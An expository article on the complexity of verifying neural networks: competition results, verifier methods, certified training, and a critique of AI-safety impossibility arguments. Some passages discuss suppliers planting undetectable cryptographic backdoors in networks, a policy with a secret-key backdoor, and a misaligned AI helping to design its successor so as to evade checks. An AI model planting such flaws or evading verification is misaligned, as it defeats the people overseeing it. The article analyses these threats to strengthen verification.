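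The weighted sum entering each hidden unit is then roughly standard normal. About half the units are active, and their random contributions add up to an output f(x) of typical size 0.7. The gradient of f, which points in the direction of fastest increase, also has a length of about 0.7. Moving x a distance of about 1 against the gradient (or along it, if f(x) is negative) is therefore typically enough to change the label. With 3,072 inputs, x has a length of about 55, so this is a change of less than 2%. The step switches only a few percent of the hidden units on or off, so f is almost linear along the way and the estimate is accurate.

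In 2020, Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved a result of this kind for networks whose layers narrow rapidly, and showed that gradient descent finds the perturbation. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues extended it to networks with a hidden layer wider than the input and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Peter Bartlett, Bubeck and Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri then covered any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. Some limit on depth is necessary, because certain very deep random networks compute an almost constant function.

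For small ε, the answer is "robust", and a simple certificate proves it for the network above. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so f changes by at most L times the distance moved, where L is the largest factor by which the hidden weights can stretch a vector. A program can compute L in polynomial time. For a large random network with as many hidden units as inputs, L is about 2, so the label cannot change within a distance of about |f(x)|/2. The gradient step finds a label change at a distance of about 1.4|f(x)|. Together, these two fast methods settle every ε outside the range between those distances, which differ by a factor of less than three. The factor is larger for wider networks, reaching about 16 with 100 hidden units per input. But in the worst case, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate r₀ to within any fixed factor if P ≠ NP.

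Training changes the distribution, so none of these theorems applies directly to a trained network. In 2022, Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir identified settings in which training a network with one hidden layer produces one that small adversarial perturbations can fool, even though a robust network that fits the same data exists. However, developers can also train specifically for robustness, in which case the correct answer is often "robust", which no single input can prove.

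### When someone chooses the network

Verification accounts for an attacker who alters a camera image or a sensor reading, because the property covers every input in the region, but this attacker does not choose the network. If a developer wants to verify a network trained in the ordinary way, the relevant instances are those that training produces, and these may never include the worst case over all networks.

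Selection can shift that distribution without ill intent. Suppose a company trains 1,000 networks, 100 of them have a flaw, and its tests detect 90 of these. The company discards those 90, so only about 1% of the remaining networks are flawed, but the tests miss every remaining flaw. The company would be badly misled if it relied on the tests' 90% detection rate to assess the networks it kept.

The worst case matters directly when a network's supplier may want to hide a flaw. The supplier can study the buyer's verifier and build instances on which it fails, as the self-defeating construction shows. Wurm reports that Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some distributions of networks have planted flaws that no efficient test can detect.

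How much this helps a dishonest supplier depends on the buyer's rule for accepting networks. A buyer who accepts any network without a known counterexample will accept a flawed one if the flaw is too hard to find. A buyer who requires a sound certificate will not accept a flawed network, but will reject some honest suppliers' safe networks because they are too hard to certify. Those suppliers can respond by training networks that are easier to certify or by supplying a proof.

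A buyer might also add noise to the weights before checking them, which may well disrupt a particular hidden construction. But by Soltanalian's theorem, if NP is not contained in BPP, no verifier using noise at the level of 2⁻¹¹ is both always correct and fast on average for every network a supplier might submit.

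## How verifiers perform on trained networks

The best evidence on how often verification succeeds comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held yearly since 2020. Eight teams entered the 2025 round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 programs and 3,618 properties (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois.

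### Bounding and splitting

α,β-CROWN begins with cheap methods. It runs an attack program, and if that finds no counterexample, it bounds the network's output with the earlier method of one line above and one line below each unstable neuron. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, called α, for all the neurons together by gradient ascent, much as developers adjust weights in training.

If the bound is still too weak, the program picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case. It computes new bounds for both, drops any case where the bound proves the property, and splits the others again.

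The β in the name is a multiplier that brings the information gained from a split into the bound. Suppose a network has output x − 2 ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1. When the neuron is active, the output is −x. The maximum of −x over the whole interval is 1, but it occurs at x = −1, where the neuron is inactive. In the active case x is never negative, so adding βx to the output, for any β ≥ 0, cannot make it smaller. The maximum of −x + βx over the whole interval is therefore still a valid upper bound for the active case, and with β = 1 it is 0, the true maximum. In this example one could simply cut the interval at 0, but in a deep network the inputs that activate a given neuron can form a complicated region. A multiplier β for each split neuron accounts for that region without a linear program.

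This makes the method well suited to GPUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the program bounds thousands of cases at once through large matrix multiplications. If a finished case shows that two neurons cannot both be active in a counterexample, the program can also add that constraint to all the other cases.

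Many unstable neurons never need to be split. If a neuron's weighted sum lies between l and u, the upper side of its triangle exceeds ReLU by at most −lu/(u − l). This gap is ½ for l = −1 and u = 1, but only about 0.01 for l = −0.01 and u = 1. The program can roughly estimate how much a split would help by multiplying the gap by the neuron's influence on the output. It can then split the most promising neurons first and stop once the property is proved. A network with 10,000 unstable neurons may need no splits if the property holds by a wide margin, while one with 40 may need billions of cases if the margin is narrow.

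A verifier's running time is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the time per case, which grows polynomially with the size of the network. The number of cases depends on how loose the bounds are and how close the network comes to violating the property, and the network's size doesn't directly determine either.

The 45 aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues first checked all have the same number of neurons, but the time needed to verify them varies with the property and the verifier. In the 2026 results, a verifier called ACT proved one property of these networks in 1.4 seconds and needed 99 seconds for another. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, took 2.1 seconds for each of the two.

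Faster hardware only modestly increases the number of neurons a verifier can split exhaustively. If a GPU bounds 100,000 cases a second, it can search a complete tree of splits on 22 neurons in 100 seconds. A GPU a thousand times faster could search a complete tree on only 32 neurons in the same time.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Each competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which is usually a few minutes or less. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 of them (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%) and failed on 209 (6%), including one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect.

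The overall rate hides large differences between benchmarks. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ten of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
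| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small image classifiers, three training methods | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
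| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG16, the largest network, but left 77 of 200 unsolved on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The properties explain part of the difference. Some of those for VGG16 let only a single pixel change, so most neurons probably stay stable. The makers of the transformer benchmark had removed the properties that a simple method could prove, along with those that an attack could refute.

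No verifier proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them, and nobody knows whether the other nine are true, so all 45 may be false.

One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much a verifier can do without splitting. It runs an attack, computes bounds with optimised slopes and then stops. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. On a malware-detection benchmark, it proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. It proved none on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but those benchmarks excluded images that a similar method could certify.

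Vibecheck placed second, solving 3,108 properties with no incorrect answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and it outperformed verifiers that research groups had been developing for years.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In certified training, the training program also computes bounds on the network's scores for all small changes to each training image. It penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong label, even if no actual change produces one. This steers training towards networks for which simple bounds are accurate.

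Interval bounds alone are a harsh penalty, especially early in training, when they are very loose. A method called MTL-IBP therefore uses a weighted average,

(1 − w) × (loss on an attacked image) + w × (loss from interval bounds),

where a larger w makes the network easier to certify, usually at some cost in accuracy.

Another approach penalizes unstable neurons directly during training. In 2019, Kai Xiao and colleagues added the penalty −tanh(1 + lu) to the training loss for each neuron, where l and u are again the limits of its weighted sum. The penalty is higher when l and u have opposite signs, which means the neuron is unstable. This made verification 4 to 13 times faster in their experiments.

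The reverse is also possible. If a neuron's weighted sum s always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs s. Replacing it with

ReLU(s − 2) − ReLU(2 − s) + 2

gives the same output but uses two unstable neurons. A tool called ReluSplitter makes problems harder by destabilising neurons in this spirit, without changing what the network computes. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still proved all 96 true properties in the ReluSplitter benchmark, which includes some unmodified networks. SuperSimple proved 28.

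Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used MTL-IBP to train networks to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten categories. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness.

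| Radius ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | seven-layer | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | seven-layer, wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | seven-layer | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | seven-layer, wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these classifiers as state of the art for certified robustness. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certification at the usual radius of 8/255 lowers accuracy by almost 40 percentage points.

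Much of this loss of accuracy seems to come from requiring a proof of robustness rather than from robustness itself. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly labelled about 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and about 74% under a standard set of attacks at 8/255. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their network was much larger and trained on far more images. Its robustness is also unproven, so a stronger attack might lower the 74%.

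Time-outs also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. At 2/255, the true share of robust, correctly labelled images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. The wider network has lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust. The time-outs for these four networks and two others trained on TinyImageNet took 35 days of computing time. Kaulen warns that verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on certified training.

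### The largest networks and the richest properties

VGG16 was the largest network in the 2026 competition. It takes images with 150,528 values, and α,β-CROWN proved some properties that allow every value to change. Other benchmarks test more complicated behaviour. One requires an object detector to still find an object after small changes to the image, and α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 images.

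Some properties are harder to verify because they concern how a machine controlled by a network behaves over time. Engineers often prove that such a machine settles into a resting state by finding a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the machine moves. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a ReLU network to be the Lyapunov function, then verify that it meets these conditions throughout a region. They prove that this verification problem is coNP-complete.

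Branch and bound has trouble here because it must bound the network and the machine's equations of motion together. The function must also be zero at the resting state, so the margin shrinks to zero nearby. Hyperlyve instead lists every region on which the network is linear. A linear function on a bounded region with flat sides is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether the function is positive. The slope is constant within each region, which simplifies the check that the function never increases.

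In one small example, a network of eight neurons divides the plane into 16 regions. Hyperlyve finds violations in ten of them and returns counterexamples for further training. Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and proves stability for systems that leading verifiers cannot handle. Like other methods that go through the regions one by one, it suits machines that can be described with a few numbers.

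Memory limits the verification of larger networks. A single hidden layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 gigabytes when bounding a network of this size. Splitting the calculation across two GPUs halved the memory on each, but in deeper networks it forced the program to use interval bounds for some layers. On a network with six layers of 256 units, the results were off by more than 700. Another scheme stores half the weights on each GPU and reassembles each layer when needed. This gave exactly the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. They used it to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 networks. The slopes α, which the program stores separately for each neuron, then took up most of the memory.

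Transformers pose additional problems, which *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes to self-attention, the step that combines information from different words. Self-attention multiplies varying quantities together and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. A verifier has to relax the products and the softmax, as well as any ReLU units.

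Useful properties are also harder to certify for language models. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding, and most verifiers check small changes to these numbers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify properties of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The changes they consider are only 3% to 7% of the size needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the guarantees don't cover replacing even one word. For results that depend on several layers, they also estimate part of the error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples, but these results are not proven because they rely on that estimate.

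Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow for actual synonyms. For each word, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. This lets them verify single layers of GPT-2 against the simpler networks that researchers use to interpret them, and they apply the same method to a billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle a full model this way, so they propose verifying one block at a time and showing that each block's possible outputs lie within the set of inputs already verified for the next block. At the sixth layer of GPT-2, the verified set was still about five times too small.

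Better verifiers would not help where the property being checked is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases, so no verifier could correctly certify that the prediction stays the same in those cases.

A guarantee for all prompts up to a given length would be far more ambitious. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. A verifier that examines the weights can treat many prompts together, but none has done this for a full language model.

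The companies with the most capable models don't publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

### What solved problems and time-outs can show

The share of properties solved in the competition does not estimate the share that verifiers could solve among all trained networks. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones to include in the main track, and the rules limit the total time for each benchmark to six hours. These rules favour problems that current verifiers can solve. But several benchmarks leave out easy properties, which lowers the share solved. For the certified CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the organisers chose 60 properties to cover a range of earlier running times, including 18 that had timed out, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

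A time-out shows only that one program didn't finish on one computer. The aircraft properties originally took from seconds to days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes each. On a benchmark about the stability of a small flying robot, PyRAT solved 8 of 80 properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80.

These results also cannot show whether running time grows polynomially or exponentially with network size, because VGG16 and the small transformers also differ in design, training, properties verified and time limits. A fair test would be to train many networks in the same way, changing only their size, and verify the same property for each.

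Kaulen's classifiers come closer to this, because each width-scaled network has a narrower counterpart. At a radius of 2/255, widening the network raised the share of time-outs from 6.6% to 14.3%. At 8/255, the share stayed at 1.3%. Two sizes per radius are too few to fit a growth curve.

### Rounding errors and false proofs

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round, so a property that is correctly proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs. For example, a network might add 16,777,216 to its input in one layer and subtract it in the next. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input, so the property "for every input between ¾ and 1, the output is at least ¾" is true. In the usual 32-bit format, numbers just above 16,777,216 are spaced 2 apart. The first layer therefore rounds the sum down to 16,777,216, the second layer outputs 0,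 and the property fails for every input in that range.

Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations may also push a computed bound slightly past the true value, which matters when the margin is small. A verifier can avoid this by always rounding its bounds outwards, and PyRAT's developers say its bounds are sound in this respect when it runs on an ordinary processor. An exact proof checker can catch mistakes in the verifier's arithmetic, but it can't detect a difference between the ideal network and the one that actually runs.

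Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property's conditions by a tiny amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if a network returns its input unchanged and the input region is 0 to 1, the output never exceeds 1, but an input of 1.00001 appears to refute this. In 2026, the organisers required every input to lie exactly within the region and ran the network with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed the stated condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned points for the program that submitted it, but did not count against another program's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on a very close case can still depend on how the computer runs the network.

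Ordinary programming errors also cause wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for nnenum. Agate, a new program, had 955 because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

These totals reveal a false proof only if someone has a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 properties as true, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may have better bounds for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The benchmark results don't show which, because the benchmark's makers had removed most of the properties with known counterexamples.

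Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. The organisers marked eight of NeuralSAT's answers on it as incorrect, and one of α,β-CROWN's.

### The comparison with SAT solvers

SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be satisfied, have a similar record. They routinely solve formulas with millions of variables that describe computer chips or software, although satisfiability is NP-complete. But they can fail on much smaller formulas. The pigeonhole formula for 21 pigeons and 20 holes has only 420 variables, yet a solver that relies on resolution would need an enormous proof, as explained earlier.

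SAT solvers do well on industrial formulas partly because, when a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, they identify which choices caused it and never try those choices together again. NeuralSAT does the same for networks by recording combinations of active and inactive neurons that it has ruled out. This helps when one small conflict explains many failures, which happens often in formulas that describe a design made of separate parts.

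The competition also included networks that encode formulas, as in the hardness proofs. Half of the 100 random formulas were satisfiable, and none had more than 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100 problems. Random formulas of this size are also easy for SAT solvers, so the result is weak evidence of how verifiers would perform on larger ones.

Three other verifiers, ACT, NNV and n2v, found a counterexample for every satisfiable formula in this benchmark, but they rarely proved that none existed. Of the 50 true properties, ACT proved one, and NNV and n2v proved none.

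The comparison with SAT solvers is limited because people usually build small, hard formulas on purpose, while ordinary training can produce small networks that verifiers cannot handle. Developers trained the vision transformers only to recognise pictures, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 selected properties undecided.

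## The argument in AI safety

Several papers on AI safety treat the hardness of verification as evidence that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao gives five arguments that alignment through machine learning is impossible. The second is that checking the safety of a policy, a rule that maps each input to an output, is "coNP-complete, even for non-zero error tolerances". In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". Agarwal limits the claim to "open-ended or unbounded input domains". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites Yao and Agarwal but describes their findings as "general worst-case results", which don't imply that every restricted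 system is hard to verify.

"Infallibly" means that the verifier is sound, "completely" that it is complete, and "tractably" that it runs in polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem also concerns a "universal" procedure, one that handles every system. With all four conditions, the claim is correct, and it is the same as step (3) or, for systems with unlimited memory, its counterpart in computability theory.

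The conclusions are often broader than step (3). Yao claims that the universe will not last long enough for anyone to verify a complex AI. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can be permanently certified as safe. Reaching these conclusions from step (3) requires assuming that a useful guarantee must exclude every failure, that it must come from a method that works on all systems, that developers cannot choose systems that are easy to check, and that certifying a system requires being able to decide every case.

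### Perfect safety and acceptable risk

Yao proves hardness by building a policy from a logical formula with m variables. The policy reads m bits, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every assignment, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

Engineers rarely demand perfection, so Yao extends the theorem to policies that may fail on a share ε of their inputs. The extension requires ε to be smaller than the smallest possible non-zero error, which for m-bit inputs is 2⁻ᵐ, or a single failing input. A policy with an error below 2⁻ᵐ has no failing inputs, so the extended theorem is the same as the original.

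*The Alignment Trap* also states that a typical safety tolerance of 10⁻⁹ lies in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. But that range includes only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, which shrinks as m grows, so greater complexity moves 10⁻⁹ out of it. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is in the range only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million 29-bit inputs. For a colour image with 3,072 values of 8 bits each, the theorem covers only tolerances below about 10⁻⁷³⁹⁸.

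A different construction proves hardness at realistic tolerances. The policy fails on exactly the permitted number of inputs in one half of its input space, and in the other half it fails wherever the formula is false. It stays within the tolerance exactly when the formula is always true, so deciding whether an error rate is at most 1% is coNP-hard too. But here a single input separates acceptable from unacceptable, and no regulator needs that much precision. About 12,000 random trials are enough to distinguish policies that fail on less than 0.5% of inputs from policies that fail on more than 1% with 99.9% reliability, however complicated the policy is.

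Yao also states a more general theorem, that impossibility results for zero error carry over to every positive error. The proof mistakenly places the set of policies with an error of at most ε inside the set with an error of at most some smaller number δ, when the second set lies inside the first. The problem is clear in an example from Agarwal, where a system with one parameter θ between 0 and 1 gives the right output for every input x above θ, so its error rate is θ. A random θ has no chance of being exactly 0, but it has a 5% chance of giving an error rate of at most 5%. Similarly, 186 of the 50,000 random policies in Yao's own simulation had a hazard probability below 1%.

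### What clean trials can prove

If a system fails on a random input with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 688, this is just under 1 in 1,000. So 688 trials without a failure show, with 99.9% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. The number of trials needed doesn't depend on the size of the system or on whether P = NP, but it grows as the failure rate to be ruled out gets smaller. The table shows how quickly it grows for a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second.

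| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials for 99.9% confidence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 688 | under 1 second |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,905 | 7 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 million | 2 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 6.9 billion | 80 days |

The bound holds only for the distribution the trials were drawn from. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. (A million miles gives only 63% confidence in that bound, and 99.9% confidence would take 6.9 million miles without an intervention.) The bound may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

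Rare failures are a problem even when the distribution stays the same. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail every 11.6 days on average. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a system fails less than once in a given period requires about seven such periods of testing without a failure. For a limit of one catastrophe a century, the test would take about 700 years, or one year with 700 copies that all face independent situations. Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be enough for a system that people use millions of times.

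Attackers make matters worse because they don't choose inputs at random. If one input in 10¹² makes a system misbehave, a billion random trials have only a 0.1% chance of finding such an input, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation beforehand. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that alignment in general must bound the worst outcomes under "fat-tailed, partly adversarial uncertainty", while mainstream AI research optimises average performance. Against an attacker, one wants a property that holds for every input in a region, which random trials cannot establish.

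### Worst-case inputs and worst-case systems

Yao uses this need to defend the worst-case analysis of verification, arguing that capable AI systems are powerful optimisers that seek out edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". This confuses two meanings of "worst case". A search for dangerous inputs is a reason to want a guarantee for all inputs, but it does not make the network harder to verify, because whoever chooses the inputs does not choose the network.

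Großmann defends worst-case analysis as appropriate for "general guarantees", which must hold in rare and difficult cases. But safety in deployment requires a guarantee that covers every input to one system, while the hardness theorem limits methods that must work on every system, which is a different kind of generality.

The two meanings coincide when an adversary designs the system, such as a dishonest supplier or a misaligned AI that helps to write its successor. *The Alignment Trap* describes a policy with a backdoor that depends on a secret key. The policy computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, and behaves catastrophically whenever the first output bit is 1. Yao argues that detecting this would require breaking the cryptography. But the first bit is 1 for about half of all inputs, so 20 random trials would miss the flaw only about once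 in a million. A planted flaw must be rare to stay hidden from such testing, and cryptographers have built flaws of that kind, as described earlier, so the worst-case worry is justified against such a designer.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that certifying every system is a different problem from certifying one. Certifying a fixed finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, but the search may be hopelessly long. Gumbau Mezquita compares it to going through the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions of chess. But exhaustive search is often unnecessary. In chess, neither player can ever have more than nine queens, since each starts with one queen and eight pawns that could be promoted. This argument covers every reachable position without examining any of them.

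A second theorem in the same paper states that, for systems that modify themselves, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Gumbau Mezquita infers that permanent certification is possible only once a system has stopped changing what it does. However, the theorem assumes that the modification rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, and a developer can choose a rule that never does. For example, if a network's last layer caps its output at 7 and only the earlier layers are retrained, the output will never exceed 7. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem need not apply when developers restrict the permitted modifications, which sacrifices some self-improvement. The paper's conclusion also leaves open whether a particular deployed system will ever fail, calling this "an empirical question about that system's specific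 behaviour".

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) provides a little evidence on how often the theoretical obstacles arise by chance. It studies a gatekeeper that must approve or reject programs after reading their code. The obstacle there is undecidability, which does not depend on whether P = NP. For example, one program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying this program would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some purpose-built adversaries, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs resemble trained AI systems even less than random networks do, so the result is weak evidence about AI in use.

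### A parallel dispute about building AI

Cognitive scientists have had a similar argument about whether anyone can build human-like AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer who can draw unlimited examples of situations paired with human-like behaviour. She wants a learning method that produces a program with human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argued that no such method runs in polynomial time unless NP is contained in BPP.

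The proof starts from a problem that is already known to be hard: telling whether some short program can predict a data set perfectly or no short program can do better than chance. An efficient learning method would solve this problem, because one could run the method on the data and test whether the resulting program beats chance on fresh examples.

Michael Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. The proof requires a learning method that works for arbitrary distributions, but the engineer only needs one that works for human behaviour, which may have a structure that makes it much easier to learn. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that the hard distributions are included, and account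 for how any actual learning method favours some patterns over others.

The objection has the same form as the one against step (4), with human behaviour in place of trained networks, and it has the same limit. Guerzhoy found a gap in an impossibility proof, and the gap may be impossible to close, but that does not show that human-like AI is easy to build.

### Guarantees without a complete verifier

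Agarwal presents the hardness results as a trilemma in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three. Certification, as defined at the start, does not need completeness, so the trilemma does not rule it out. The claim in the title *No Certificate for Alignment* depends on also requiring completeness over the full range of inputs.

Agarwal's second argument would hold even if P = NP. A polynomial-time verifier can query a system on only finitely many inputs, so an aligned system and a misaligned one may give identical answers to every query. In the example with the parameter θ, a system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between these values, so a verifier that never queries in that interval cannot distinguish them.

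This assumes that the verifier cannot read the weights. A verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even one that cannot read θ can certify every aligned system except the one with θ = 0.05 by making a single query at x = 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound avoids this by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its queries. In practice, the verifier would know the specification before choosing them. Methods such as interval propagation read the weights and cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation.

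Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at or above ½ on a square. Interval propagation certified smaller boxes covering up to 49% of the square's area. For the whole square, it proved only that the output was at least 0.0002, and Agarwal presents this shortfall as the gap that the theorem guarantees. But the looseness of interval propagation is enough to explain the shortfall. A network of this size has at most 529 linear pieces, and an exact verifier solving 1,000 linear programs a second could check them all in about half a second. The property may also be false, since the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points.

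Pérez-Acle gives a more useful account of what a gatekeeper needs, which is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It could, for instance, admit only programs whose code never mentions the forbidden action. This rejects some harmless programs, such as one that mentions the action in a line that never runs. Some loss is unavoidable, because any sound rulebook of n bits omits a safe program of about n bits. The loss matters only if someone needs one of the omitted programs.

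### Designs that come with proofs

Some AI safety researchers would base the whole field on this. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that they meet a specification. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, but nobody would have to trust those systems, as with the supplied proofs described earlier.

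They expect that these programs "will generally not be neural networks", whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Verifying arbitrary code is undecidable, but the proposal doesn't require this, because whoever writes the program can choose one that has a proof and write the program and its proof together.

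Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. They compare these approaches with bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers didn't need a method for assessing every conceivable structure, because they could build the kinds of bridges their theory covered.

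Part of the programme has advanced quickly. Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones and noted that verifying an entire operating system kernel had taken "gargantuan effort". Three years later, Claude proved security properties of the 123 software libraries mentioned earlier, which are the narrow, well-defined properties they had recommended starting with. No one has had comparable success with the more ambitious part of their plan, which is to turn what a large language model has learned into verifiable code.

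### The specification and the world model

Critics of these proposals doubt that computing time was ever the main obstacle, and the formal set-up of *The Alignment Trap* happens to support them. The paper defines harm as a function of the policy's output alone. If a program can compute this function, a developer can add a filter to any policy to replace every harmful output with a safe one. The combined system is then safe on all inputs, and the proof is one line long. This works even for the policy with the secret key, and the filter doesn't require the key.

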